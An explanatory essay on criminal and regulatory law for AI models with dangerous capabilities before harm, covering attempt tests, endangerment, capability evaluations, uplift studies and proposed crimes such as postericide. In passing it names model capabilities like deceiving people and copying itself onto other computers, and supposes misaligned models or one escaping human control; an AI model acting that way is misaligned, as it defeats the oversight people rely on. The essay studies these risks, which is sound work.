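# Regulating dangerous AI capabilities before any harm has occurred

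## Ways the law acts before harm, and what a dangerous AI capability is

Regulating dangerous AI capabilities before harm means restricting or penalising an AI company because of what its system could help someone do, even though nobody has done it yet. The system is usually a model, the trained software behind products such as chatbots, and the company or person that trains it is its developer. Suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The question is what the state may do while the model is still on the developer's own computers and nobody has come to harm.

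If the state waits for proof that an AI capability is dangerous, the first proof may be an attack, but acting sooner means acting against a company over something that may never happen. Criminal law has long dealt with the same problem in people who carry crowbars at night or drive home drunk, so its methods are a sensible place to start.

### Crimes that are complete before anyone is hurt

An inchoate offence is a crime that is complete before the intended harm occurs. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Inchoate offences* covers the three main kinds in English law.

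Under section 1 of the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person commits an attempt by doing something "more than merely preparatory" to a crime while intending to commit it. A burglar caught forcing a window is guilty of an attempt, even if he then changes his mind. Conspiracy applies earlier, because the agreement itself is the crime. Two friends who agree to rob a shop are guilty as soon as they agree, even if one of them backs out within the hour. It is also an offence to encourage or assist a crime. Someone who lends a neighbour a ladder, believing that the neighbour will use it for a burglary, commits this offence even if the neighbour stays at home. Suspicion is not enough, and the lender has a defence if lending the ladder was reasonable in the circumstances.

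All of these depend on a crime that somebody has in mind, whereas endangerment offences are crimes of creating a risk. The legal philosopher Duff, in *Criminalizing Endangerment*, separates attacks from endangerments by what it means if no harm follows. An attacker has then failed, but a person who merely endangers others may be relieved, since the harm was only a side effect that the person cared too little about. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, contains a general offence of recklessly endangering another person. English law punishes only particular kinds of endangerment, such as dangerous driving.

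An endangerment offence is concrete if a court must find real danger in the case before it, and abstract if the law presumes danger from the type of conduct. Duff and Marshall (2015) point out in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* that German drink-driving law has one of each. Under the abstract offence, a driver who is unfit through drink faces up to a year in prison, even on an empty road. If the driver puts a cyclist's life in danger, the concrete offence applies and the maximum rises to five years.

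Such presumptions catch some harmless people. Many countries set a fixed blood alcohol limit for drivers, and a few drivers know that they can drive safely above it. Duff and Marshall think "abstract endangerment" is a misleading name for what these drivers do, because they don't endanger anyone, even abstractly. Fissell (2014), in *Abstract Risk and the Politics of the Criminal Law*, gives an example further removed from injury, a teenager caught with a beer, who may be mature and may never drink it.

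Possession offences punish having, making or supplying a thing because of what it can be used for. The English offence of *Going equipped for stealing, etc* applies to anyone who, away from home, has with them an article for use in burglary or theft, such as a crowbar. It carries up to three years in prison. An article made or adapted for stealing is in itself evidence of what the carrier meant to do with it.

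The developer with the weapon-capable model fits none of these offences well. It has not tried or agreed with anyone to cause harm, and while the model stays unreleased it has assisted nobody. Endangerment and possession come closer, since the developer is keeping something that could do great damage in the wrong hands, perhaps behind poor security. But the developer probably plans to sell help with coding and homework, not to commit a crime as the crowbar's owner does. England also has no general endangerment offence, so a prosecutor there would need one written for this kind of case.

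### Five responses, and why punishment is the hardest to justify

Besides punishment, a state can do at least four things about the model. They are easy to confuse, partly because several of them involve payments.

| Response | What it would mean for the developer | Must harm have happened first? |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | A criminal conviction, with a fine for the company or prison for a manager | No, if an offence covers the conduct |
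| Civil penalty | A payment to the state for breaking a rule, with no conviction | No |
| Court order | A judge's instruction to do something or to stop, for instance to keep the model off the market | No, a threat of harm can be enough |
| Licence or ban | A permission that the developer must get before training or releasing a model, or a flat prohibition | No |
| Damages | Compensation to the people whom the model has harmed | Yes |

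Pre-harm enforcement means penalties and court orders imposed on a developer before its model has caused harm. Licensing for AI has been under discussion since at least 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) considered two ways to make developers follow safety standards: a supervisory authority with power to sanction them, or a licence requirement for releasing the most capable models and possibly for training them.

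Punishment differs from other legal measures because it carries blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law*, a criminal sentence is meant to make the offender lose something, whereas damages are meant to compensate for the victim's loss and could in principle leave the defendant no worse off than before the wrong. Even before sentencing, a conviction condemns the offender by conveying that the conduct reflects badly on them, which a finding of civil liability does not do by itself. A criminal record can then bar a person from a profession, from voting or from entering another country. Those consequences largely explain why criminal defendants get stronger protections than other defendants, above all the rule that the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

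Punishing people requires a justification that restricting them does not. In *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), the philosopher Husak argued that punishment deliberately inflicts hardship, that it is hard to see how anyone could justify this unless the person deserves it, and that a person deserves it only for wrongful and blameworthy conduct. A speed limit has to reduce accidents without burdening drivers unreasonably, but justifying it doesn't require showing that the drivers are blameworthy.

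Duff and Marshall separate the decision to regulate from the decision to punish. A legislature may regulate an activity because doing so will efficiently prevent harm, without showing that everyone it restricts is dangerous. It then asks whether breaking the rule is wrong enough to punish. They give the example of an unlicensed gun owner who is as careful as any licensed one and puts nobody at risk. If she deserves punishment, it is for disregarding a legitimate public rule.

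The line is less sharp in practice. Civil courts sometimes punish too, by awarding exemplary damages, and a ban on releasing a model could cost a company far more than a criminal fine, so severity is a poor way to tell the two responses apart. The two steps still help with the developer's case. A state could have good reason to keep the model off the market even if the developer had done nothing wrong, but it would need a further reason, such as defiance of the ban, to punish anyone.

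### Capability, use and intention

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that would materially help cause grave harm, whether or not anyone has used it that way. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives an early and influential list of nine such capabilities, including attacking computer systems, deceiving and manipulating people, helping to acquire or build weapons, and copying itself onto other computers. The paper is concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

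A capability is distinct from its use and from the intention behind that use. A chemist who knows how to make nerve gas has a capability. Making the gas is a use of it, and wanting to kill people with the gas is an intention. All three belong to one person in this example, but they are usually separate with AI. The model has the capability, while the use and the intention belong to some future customer or thief. The developer may not want the harm, or even the capability. Models pick up their abilities in training, and as Shevlane and colleagues note, a developer can end up with a model skilled at weapons design without trying to build one.

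Intention in the legal sense belongs to people. For models, researchers measure the more modest notion of propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats propensity as separate from capability and gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which will do worse at persuasion than its skills alone would predict. Propensity matters because harm can occur either when a person misuses a model or when the model is misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as a cautious rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment.

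That rule is sensible for an engineer deciding how many locks to fit, but it is more contentious as a basis for law, because it assumes that somebody will do something harmful, which prosecutors would normally have to prove in a criminal court. Anderljung and colleagues would have the law act even earlier. They define frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of their time, as ones that could have dangerous capabilities, so that safety duties apply before anyone knows whether a given model has them. They concede that their definition is too imprecise for a statute and that nobody has settled where "sufficiently dangerous" begins.

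### How developers test for a dangerous capability

A capability evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous capability. The quickest kind is a fixed set of questions, which a developer can run in an afternoon and use to compare models. Another is red-teaming, in which testers try to get the model to produce harmful material. But a model may answer hard questions about viruses without being much help to someone working in a laboratory. A red-team exercise typically stops once the harmful text appears, so it doesn't show what a reader could have done with the text or could have found with a search engine.

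The missing quantity is uplift: how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm over what they could do without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend measuring it with an experiment in three arms. Some people attempt a task with ordinary tools such as web search, the model attempts it alone, and other people attempt it with the model's help. The main result is a ratio,

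U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without it).

If 10 in 100 novices manage the task with a search engine and 30 in 100 manage it with the model, U, the ratio of the two success rates, is 3. If nobody manages it without the model and some do with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has turned people who couldn't do the task into a possible threat.

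The ratio can mislead. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives a U of 5, which looks worse than the 3 above, even though it adds only 4 successes per thousand people, compared with 200. In a small study, the unaided group may also score zero by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for samples large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. They find that existing studies by AI companies are often too small or lack a control group.

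Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one. They then have to argue that success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one. Each model also needs more than one measure of uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between help writing a new plan and help improving an existing one, and the same model could provide different amounts of uplift for each.

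The developer in the example tested its own model, so a regulator might want a second opinion. Companies increasingly bring in outside evaluators before release, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time. Much of the evidence about a dangerous capability is therefore first held by the company that the law would act against.

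### Where AI stands in late 2026

The developer's case is now plausible. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how coding agents went from completing a programmer's lines to working autonomously. The same coding skill can be used for both cyberattack and defence. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review from February 2026, warned that restricting harmful uses in cybersecurity can slow defenders looking for the same flaws as attackers, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

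In biology, even models that anyone can download do well on written tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of one coding model, lists a score of 40.7% on a virology test for OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b, compared with 22.0% for human experts. The February review found that AI can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but it remained very uncertain how much this raises the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making a weapon. Developers have released considerably stronger models since then, so AI can now do at least what the review described.

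### Three conditions and two rivals

Criminal law usually sets three conditions for punishing conduct that has hurt nobody. The first is proximity, which concerns how close the conduct must come to the harm. The second is dangerousness, which concerns how likely and how serious the threatened harm is. The third is mens rea, the mental state the crime requires, which may be purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence.

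Two other approaches omit some or all of these. Precautionary regulation restricts an activity because it may cause grave harm, without requiring proof of harm or fault. Tort liability lets the developer act but makes it pay damages to anyone it harms.

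## The case for acting against risk, and its limits

The argument for pre-harm enforcement against AI developers has four premises:

1. Imposing an unjustified risk of grave harm on other people is wrong, or is at least something the state may prevent.
2. Some AI capabilities impose such a risk before anyone misuses them.
3. A state that waits for the harm loses the chance to prevent it and, if the harm is irreversible, the chance to put it right.
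4. Restricting the capability is necessary, and the burden is in proportion to the danger.

If all four premises hold, a state may keep a model off the market because it could help a novice make a biological weapon. But each premise faces a serious objection, and the objections are stronger when the state wants to punish the developer as well as block the model.

### Whether risk alone harms anyone

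John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. This harm principle is the usual starting point for liberal accounts of criminal law, and it at first seems to protect a developer whose model has hurt nobody.

Duff and Marshall distinguish two versions of the harm principle. One gives the state reason to criminalise conduct that itself causes harm or creates a danger of it. The other supports any regulation that efficiently prevents harm, such as licensing rules that bind even a careful gun owner. Mill's own statement of the principle is about preventing harm, and it covers every kind of coercion, including licences and bans. A ban on releasing an AI model could therefore satisfy Mill's principle without proof that the developer had harmed anyone.

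Husak worries that this principle covers too much. People who drop out of school may be more likely to commit crimes later, but hardly anyone would prosecute them for dropping out. Limiting the principle to unreasonable risks helps, since doctors, drivers and bridge-builders all create risks that we accept. But someone then has to decide which risks are unreasonable. Husak notes that whether it is unreasonable to drive at 60 miles per hour rather than 55 on the New Jersey Turnpike depends on a delicate balance of costs and benefits. That balance would change if cars became safer, but the right not to be battered doesn't change in that way. He therefore prefers to say that creating a risk need not violate anyone's rights, although the state may still punish it for making later violations more likely.

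Philosophers also disagree about whether exposure to a risk is a harm in itself. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Finkelstein's *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) would count Adam as harmed. A student essay in *Lex Loci* (2013) says she treats exposure to risk as a form of harm on a par with physical injury.

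The legal philosopher Stephen Perry disagrees. As *Lex Loci* reconstructs his argument, in a deterministic world the car was either going to hit Adam or it wasn't. Someone with full information could have said which, and would have found no further "risk" that set back Adam's health. Finkelstein replies that this matters only if bad outcomes such as injuries are the only harms that count, which is the point in dispute. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, raises a related objection to statistical risk, the frequency of a harm in a group. He argues that if torts and crimes require harm, imposing such a risk should be neither.

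John Oberdiek defends a third position in *Imposing Risk* (2017), that risk matters because it reduces a person's autonomy. Someone who hides a trap on a footpath takes away a safe route, even from a walker who happens to step over the trap.

Perry's objection is hard to answer if harm means being physically worse off, but the argument for acting early can hold even if the objection succeeds. Beth may have wronged Adam without harming him, which Rowe says several plausible accounts imply. The state can also stop drunk drivers to prevent injuries, whether or not a near miss counts as harm. The dispute matters more for punishment, which requires a wrong.

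### Two reckless drivers

Two drivers race through the same town at the same speed, both aware of the danger. One hits and kills a pedestrian who steps into the road, and the other gets home without incident. Under the most common American definition, which Cahill (2007) gives in *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and Design*, reckless homicide means causing a death while consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Only the first driver can be guilty of it. The second may have committed an endangerment offence, which usually carries a much lighter sentence. Philosophers call this moral luck, because how much someone is to blame seems to depend on something they didn't control.

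Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan think luck should make no difference. In their theory of criminal law, a person is culpable for choosing to unleash a risk without good enough reason, and both drivers made that choice. By the same reasoning, a reckless developer would be fully blameworthy before anyone misused its model.

But they are also among the sharpest critics of punishing people early. *Risk and Inchoate Crimes* (2011) argues that inchoate crimes, as they define them, do not deserve punishment at all. Someone who intends to do wrong tomorrow can still change their mind. Intentions about the future are also conditional, and nobody yet knows what circumstances will make the act better or worse. For AI, this puts the emphasis on the moment when the developer gives up control. Training a model and locking it away resembles preparation. Publishing its weights, the numbers that make up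 the trained model, is final because the developer can't retrieve the copies. Storing the weights behind poor security also goes beyond preparation, because a thief could take them at any time.

Duff's distinction between attacks and endangerments leads to a different assessment of the lucky driver, who never set out to hurt anyone. McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, uses Duff's account to argue that reckless people do wrong because they know the reasons against endangering others and fail to act on them. Most AI developers who deserve blame would deserve it for this kind of recklessness, so convicting one as though it had joined a terrorist plot would misdescribe what it did.

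One could also argue that the danger itself makes early punishment fair. Duff and Marshall imagine a driver who takes a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. The driver creates a risk of harm if a car is coming, but only takes a risk of creating one if the road is empty. English law treats both cases as dangerous driving, but someone who thinks punishment requires actual danger might acquit the driver when the road is empty. Husak moves toward that view when he argues that people charged with a crime of risk should have a chance to show that their act did not increase the risk.

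Suppose a developer releases a powerful model without testing it, and later tests show the model to be harmless. The developer would have a defence if the law punished only the creation of actual danger, but not if it punished the culpable choice to take a known risk. A legislature drafting an offence would have to choose between these views, and existing law offers limited guidance. According to Robinson, in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, American risk offences typically define when someone's disregard of a risk is blameworthy without saying which risks the law prohibits.

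### Whether an unused capability puts people at risk

A model on a server does nothing by itself. It gives off no radiation, unlike radioactive material, which Husak suggests is harmful to possess illegally regardless of its use. Misuse of a model depends on another person's choice, and criminal law limits when one person can be blamed for what another might do.

The law sometimes has good reason to act before harm occurs. Duff and Marshall consider someone who leaves a gun and ammunition in a parked car, where a thief might find them. The owner seems to have taken a risk with other people's safety. They add that people will disagree about how much care such an owner owes, so a prudent legislature will write specific rules about who may own a gun and where to keep it. Model weights raise the same issue, and rules on storing them could spare courts from deciding case by case what reasonable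 care required.

The harder problem is choosing what to compare the risk with. Husak observes that using contraceptives increases the risk of pregnancy compared with abstinence but not compared with unprotected sex. Similarly, a new model may raise the chance of a biological attack if novices would otherwise have only a search engine, but add almost nothing if they can already download one nearly as good. Because the added risk depends on the alternatives, a capability that is dangerous one year can add little risk two years later.

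If ten companies publish similar models in the same month, each can say that its own release made little difference, even though together they have made an attack easier. Duff and Marshall describe the same problem with pollution, where one household's rubbish in a river threatens nobody's health but a whole town's does. For pollution, the philosopher Joel Feinberg recommended a regulator with power to grant, withhold and suspend licences, and Husak suggests that criminal penalties may be the wrong tool. This is a reason to prefer licensing to criminal penalties for AI capabilities that become dangerous through many similar releases.

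Only some unused capabilities impose risks, and only at some times, so the evidence has to be specific to the capability and the time. In biology, models have improved since the February 2026 expert review. This strengthens the case for acting but does not settle the doubts raised in the review about the size of the real-world risk.

### What a state loses by waiting

Damages can pay for a broken leg after the fact, but they can't compensate the dead, and a company that caused a pandemic may not have enough money to pay the survivors. Small risks also add up over time. McKinnon cites the *Stern Review*, a 2006 British government report on climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. Over a century, that becomes a chance of about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

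Acting early also harms people, because much of what the state fears will never happen. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, in *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, quotes the criminologist Lucia Zedner's description of "pre-crime" as forestalling "that which has not yet occurred and may never do so". For example, English courts used the sentence of Imprisonment for Public Protection to hold offenders they judged dangerous, often for far longer than their crimes deserved. In Tzannetaki and Billis's *Interview with Professors Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner* (2020), the criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth rejected the sentence outright and said the evidence for locking people up to prevent future crimes was weak.

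Husak also objects that a law against getting drunk in bars would be disrespectful, because it would treat drinkers as less than responsible. Many of them call a taxi, but the law would punish them before anyone knew whether they were going to drive. A developer that has trained a model likewise has time before release to train it to refuse dangerous requests, restrict its sale to vetted laboratories, or decide not to release it.

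A state can act later than the first suspicion of danger without waiting for deaths, by intervening at the last point when someone still controls the model. For a model that customers use over the internet, that point may come late, since the developer can withdraw the service after signs of misuse. For downloadable weights, it comes at publication. Publication is irreversible, unlike a delay of a few months, which supports a temporary hold while testers finish their work but not a permanent ban based on a mere possibility. Reasoning from irreversibility alone is close to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of proof is no reason to delay protection.

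### Whether a ban is necessary and proportionate

Suppose a legislature makes it a crime to release any model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. Husak proposes five limits on crimes of risk, and this ban satisfies some of them better than others.

| Husak's limit | How the ban does |
|---|---|
| The outcome risked must be one that it would be right to criminalise if someone caused it on purpose | It passes, since mass killing is a crime. A ban on models that are good at political persuasion would fail, because persuading voters is lawful. |
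| The offender must be highly culpable towards that outcome | It fails if it covers developers who could not have known of the danger. Most developers want to make money, so prosecutors could rarely prove a purpose to kill. |
| The conduct must really increase the risk | It depends on uplift studies. A ban based only on a model's size would catch harmless models. |
| The conduct must not be too remote from the harm | Release is closer than training, but an attacker would still have to get materials and build the weapon. |
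| Someone who abandons the conduct in time should escape liability | It needs a defence for a developer that withdraws the model before anyone can misuse it. |

Husak endorses the last limit only tentatively, and he leaves open how culpable an offender must be. His example of a case that divides people is a shopkeeper who sells a gun for profit, knowing the buyer may commit a crime. The developer's position is similar, except that one release can reach millions of customers.

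His later book, *Overcriminalization* (2008), puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to create a new crime. Green's *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?* retells the book's example of a state that wants people to eat fewer doughnuts. The state needs only a modest reason to tax doughnuts or ban advertisements for them, but a much better one to punish people for eating them, because people's interest in not being punished is far weightier than their interest in eating doughnuts. By the same reasoning, evidence that would justify delaying a model's release might fall well short of justifying a prison sentence.

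Husak also argues that a criminal law must directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Preventing biological attacks is clearly a substantial interest, but it is less obvious that a ban would advance it. Husak argues that drug laws push some users towards other drugs, and a national ban could similarly push people towards foreign models or copies already in circulation. While the model stays on the developer's computers, vetting customers and blocking dangerous requests might protect the public almost as well as a ban. These measures work poorly once the weights are public, since users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. On this reasoning, a ban on publishing the weights is much easier to defend than a ban on the model.

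Green adds that Husak gives too little weight to a law's downsides. A law could pass every test and still do more harm than good, for instance by denying a useful tool to scientists working on vaccines. Others doubt that the tests restrain governments much. *Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship* finds that new British terrorism and money-laundering offences are compatible with the tests, and suggests that Husak's theory may legitimize the kind of law he set out to limit.

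Ashworth and Zedner are more concerned with how the state uses its preventive powers. Their Oxford research started from the view that a state has a duty to protect people, but they question the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's claim that preventing crime is in all respects better than punishing it. According to the University of Oxford's *Preventive Justice Project*, their book *Preventive Justice* (2014) sets out procedural safeguards, principled limits, and provisions for oversight and review. The book also discusses a presumption of harmlessness, the counterpart of the presumption of innocence for people who might do harm in future.

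Ashworth and Zedner are especially critical of a two-step procedure common in English law. A court applying civil rules first orders a person who may be dangerous to stay away from places such as playgrounds. Breaking the order is a crime, in many cases punishable by up to five years in prison, and Ashworth describes the liability as strict. The state can therefore imprison someone without proving the original danger to the criminal standard. In Tzannetaki and Billis's interview, Zedner calls this "under-criminalisation", because the state imposes something like punishment without the protections of a criminal trial. She also complains that authorities announce some orders covering public places only on small notices stuck to lampposts.

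A regulator could do the same to an AI developer, by getting a civil order against a release and prosecuting any breach. Ashworth and Zedner's concerns suggest ways to make this fairer. The developer should know in advance which capabilities the law covers, and should be able to challenge the tests before an independent court. Prosecutors should have to prove fault in the breach. The order should also expire or be reviewed, because a capability that is rare today may soon be common. Still, their strongest objections concern people who lose their liberty because of predictions. A model has no liberty to lose, so it is less unjust to presume that a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise than to presume this of a person. Managers who could go to prison are still entitled to full criminal safeguards.

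### A crime of endangering humanity

The case for punishing endangerment is strongest when the danger is to everyone, since few people, if any, would be left to hold a trial afterwards. McKinnon proposes a new international crime of "postericide", which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Prosecutors would have to show that the accused started or worsened a process that could wipe out the species if it continued, but not that humanity came close to extinction. She compares the offence to drink-driving, where the conduct only has to be of a dangerous type.

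One of McKinnon's illustrations is a fossil fuel company that cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. After a financial crash, the company collapses and the spraying stops. Greenhouse gases have continued to build up, and total warming, which was about 4°C when the spraying began, rises rapidly to 7°C or more. No one in the story wants to destroy humanity, which is why she includes recklessness in her proposed crime. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a narrower crime, omnicide, limited to destroying humanity on purpose. That would cover a cult that used an AI model to design a plague, but not the developer that carelessly supplied the model.

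McKinnon argues that people living through a near extinction would lose their security on a vast scale, along with any assurance of future safety. International criminal law already exists to protect people's basic rights from widespread attack, so she sees protecting them from this loss as an extension of its purpose. She does not rely on the claim that humanity's survival is valuable in itself, which she thinks would be hard to fit into criminal law.

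Nobody can say exactly how much a given act raises the chance of extinction. McKinnon draws on the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that once the probability is above some minimum, its exact value doesn't matter if three things are true: the possible loss is massive; we understand well how it would happen, and the conditions for it are building up; and prevention would not cost too much.

AI does not easily meet the second of these conditions. McKinnon herself puts it among the technological dangers for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory than for climate change or nuclear war. A plague made with a model's help comes closer to meeting it than a model that escapes human control, because scientists understand how epidemics spread. The comparison with drink-driving also fails here, because legislatures can set a blood alcohol limit by looking at how often drivers at each level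 kill someone, and there are no such figures for extinction. Most of the AI disasters that governments worry about would in any case fall far short of extinction, so other laws, rather than postericide, would have to cover a developer who risked 50,000 deaths.

There are also legal obstacles. McKinnon acknowledges that existing international crimes all require intention and that none punishes merely creating a danger. International courts also try individuals, whereas an extinction risk would probably come from a state or a large company. One contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* similarly argues that adding ecocide, a proposed crime of severe environmental destruction, would not reach the legal persons mainly responsible without wider changes to the treaty behind the International Criminal Court.

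McKinnon's most troubling doubt is that people who feared prosecution for postericide might go to great lengths to hide what they were doing, and so make the danger worse. This is a practical worry with AI because developers run many of the tests that reveal dangerous capabilities. A manager who could go to prison for knowingly taking a risk would have a reason not to run those tests.

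## Proximity, or how close to harm conduct must come

Many serious crimes begin with something lawful, such as buying a knife or hiring a car. The proximity condition separates these early steps from conduct close enough to the harm to punish. English and American courts have developed it mostly in attempt cases, using four main tests that set the threshold at different points. The choice of test matters for AI because a developer takes many steps, over months or years, before anyone can misuse its model.

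### Four tests of attempt

Under the last-act test, conduct becomes an attempt only once the offender has done everything that depends on him, which is later than under any other test. In *Eagleton*, an English case of 1854, a baker supplied underweight loaves for the poor of a parish and got credit for full-weight ones. The parish had not yet paid him, but nothing more depended on him, so the judges called it an attempt. They would have decided differently if he had still needed to send in another account. Lord Diplock later said that an offender must have "crossed the Rubicon and burnt his boats", a remark that the Crown Court in Northern Ireland quoted in *The King v Sean Farrell and Ciaran Maguire* (2025). The drawback is that a gunman with his finger on the trigger has not yet done his last act, so the test would not treat his conduct as an attempt.

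American courts set the threshold earlier by asking whether the defendant had come dangerously close to success. In *Commonwealth v. Peaslee* (1901), a Massachusetts carriage painter who was in debt had set out turpentine and packing material in his insured workshop. Someone still had to take a candle from a shelf about six feet away, stand it in a pan of turpentine and light it. The painter offered an employee $25 and then $50 to do this, but the employee refused. Later the two drove towards the building, but a quarter of a mile away the painter said he had changed his mind and turned back.

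Chief Justice Holmes wrote that preparation can amount to an attempt if it comes "very near to the accomplishment of the act", because the intent to finish then makes the crime very probable. Gathering the materials without a present intent to light them would be too remote. The court set the conviction aside only because the indictment omitted the offer to the employee. Holmes thought that a properly drawn indictment could have succeeded, although he did not decide whether the crime was an attempt.

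The New York Court of Appeals applied the same test in *People v. Rizzo* (1927). Four men, two of them armed, drove around New York looking for a man who was due to carry a payroll of about $1,200. Police followed and arrested them before they found him. The court praised the police but reversed Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery, because the men had not found their target and so had not come dangerously close to robbing him. Rizzo's three companions had not appealed, so they remained in prison although the court had held that the group's conduct was not an attempt. The judges suggested asking the governor to help them.

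The Model Penal Code would probably have covered all four. Under section 5.01, *Criminal Attempt*, a person is guilty if they intentionally take "a substantial step in a course of conduct planned to culminate in" the crime. The step must strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. The Code's examples include searching for the intended victim, scouting the place, and possessing materials specially designed for the crime. According to a treatise chapter, *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, this test shifts attention from what the person still has to do to what they have already done. The premise is that someone who has intentionally gone this far is dangerous enough to stop, even if the crime is some way off.

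England's test, an act "more than merely preparatory" to the crime, falls somewhere in between, and judges have struggled to say where. In *R v Gary William Geddes* (1996), the defendant had trespassed on school premises and been in a lavatory with a large knife, rope and masking tape. The prosecution said he was waiting to capture a boy. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had only got ready to commit the crime. In *Regina v Campbell (Tony)*, a man with an imitation gun had walked almost to the door of a post office he planned to rob, and this too counted as mere preparation.

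The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, called the reasoning in *Geddes* far too narrow. It pointed out that, under that reasoning, a man creeping up behind his victim with his hands out to strangle her would not be guilty of attempted murder if a police officer seized his hands just before he struck.

Courts have recently been stricter with defendants. A 2025 ruling in Northern Ireland, which has the same test, concerned a bomb left under a police officer's car. The officer saw a man crouching there and rapped on the window, and he ran away. He had not attached the bomb to the car, and he still had to set three switches. The defence compared him to a gunman who had not yet loaded his weapon. The Crown Court rejected the comparison and held that the attempt began when the man got out of the car that had brought him there, carrying the bomb and intending to kill. It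 treated stealing the vehicles and driving to the house as mere preparation.

Physical distance is not decisive either. The same ruling quotes a 2021 English appeal judgment in which the court explained that a murderer usually has to be near the victim, but a parent can begin abducting a child a long way from the port or airport. An AI developer may be thousands of miles from anyone its model could help to kill, so proximity has to mean the number and kind of steps remaining before harm.

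Those steps may also be more likely to count as close enough when the harm is very grave. Holmes wrote that the required closeness can vary with how much people fear the crime. The Law Commission likewise accepts that English courts may treat earlier steps as sufficient for more serious offences. This would help a prosecutor in a case about a planned epidemic, who would still have to prove that the defendant intended it.

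### Room to turn back

Lawyers call the interval before an attempt the *locus poenitentiae*, the place for repentance. Holmes favored not punishing conduct in this interval partly because a person who still has to act may change their mind, so the crime is less likely than their plans suggest. Not punishing them yet also gives them a reason to stop, since someone who is already guilty gains less by giving up, and it respects their ability to make a better decision.

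The Model Penal Code draws the line early and compensates with a defence of renunciation for a person who abandons the crime completely and voluntarily. A burglar who leaves because he has noticed a new alarm does not qualify, and neither does one who decides to come back next week. English law has no such defence once the attempt is complete, so where it draws the line matters more.

A renunciation defence should cover a developer that deletes a model because of alarming test results, but not one that hides the model because inspectors are coming or postpones its release until they have gone. Where making the model is already an offence, a developer without this defence would have less reason to delete it.

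### The tests applied to one model

Suppose that the founder of an AI company wants strangers to start an epidemic and trains a model to help them. Suppose also that prosecutors can prove what he wants, and that the strangers count as carrying out his crime. The table shows, for each stage, whether courts would probably find that he had attempted murder.

| Stage | Last act | Dangerous proximity | Substantial step | More than merely preparatory |
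|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to train the model | No | No | No | No |
| Training it | No | No | Perhaps, if he designs it specially for the attack | No |
| Finding that it can help make a weapon | No | No | Perhaps, if he keeps it for the attack | No |
| Using it internally to write instructions for attackers | No | Unlikely | Yes | Unlikely |
| Selling access to would-be attackers | Arguable | Only if an attacker is nearly ready | Yes | Probably |
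| Releasing the weights | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Probably |
| A stranger starts to carry out an attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two versions of the last-act test give different results when the founder sells access. Like the baker in *Eagleton*, he has done everything he needs to do, which satisfies one version. The other requires him to have passed the point of no return, and he has not, because he can still cut the customers off.

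Whether release meets the dangerous proximity test is arguable for a different reason. If no capable attacker has yet downloaded the model, the founder resembles Rizzo, who was still looking for someone to rob. But in *Commonwealth v. Kennedy*, a poisoning case, Holmes said that acts are usually near enough if the criminal expects them to work without doing anything more himself. Publishing weights fits that description if a court is willing to treat a stranger's decision to misuse the model like a poison taking effect.

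Finding the capability changes what the founder knows, but not what the model can do. Under a strict proximity test, the discovery therefore counts for little, even though it is the most natural moment for a regulator to step in.

Now suppose that the founder wants only to sell help with coding and homework. Every "yes" in the table becomes a "no", including the one for release, because an attempt generally requires an intention to commit the crime. Lack of intent is not the only problem, because all but the last-act test measure progress along the defendant's plan. The carriage painter's plan was meant to end in a fire, so a court could count the steps between the shelf and the fire. An ordinary developer's plan ends in sales, and there is no agreed way to measure how far along that plan a massacre would occur.

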